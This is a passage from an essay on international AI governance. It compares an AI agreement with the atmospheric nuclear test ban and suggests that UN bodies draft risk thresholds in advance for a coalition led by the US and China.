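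An agreement on AI would be harder to reach than the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, for two reasons. First, other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, which let the negotiators avoid the dispute about inspections, but a training run may look like any other work in a data centre. Second, a small coalition on AI would achieve little without both the United States and China, which have the leading companies and trust each other least. Countries without such companies could do little more than restrict access to their own markets.

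If a small coalition is likely to move first, the wider process can still influence it. The UN's scientists and the Global Dialogue could draft thresholds now, including limits that poorer countries consider essential, so that governments have a text ready if a crisis makes them willing to sign one. Without that text, a few governments would have to write the rules during an emergency, with little time to ask others how much risk they could bear. The coalition's members could bind themselves at once, let any country join on published terms, and give countries outside the coalition a vote at the first review, though a powerful founder might refuse to give outsiders that vote.
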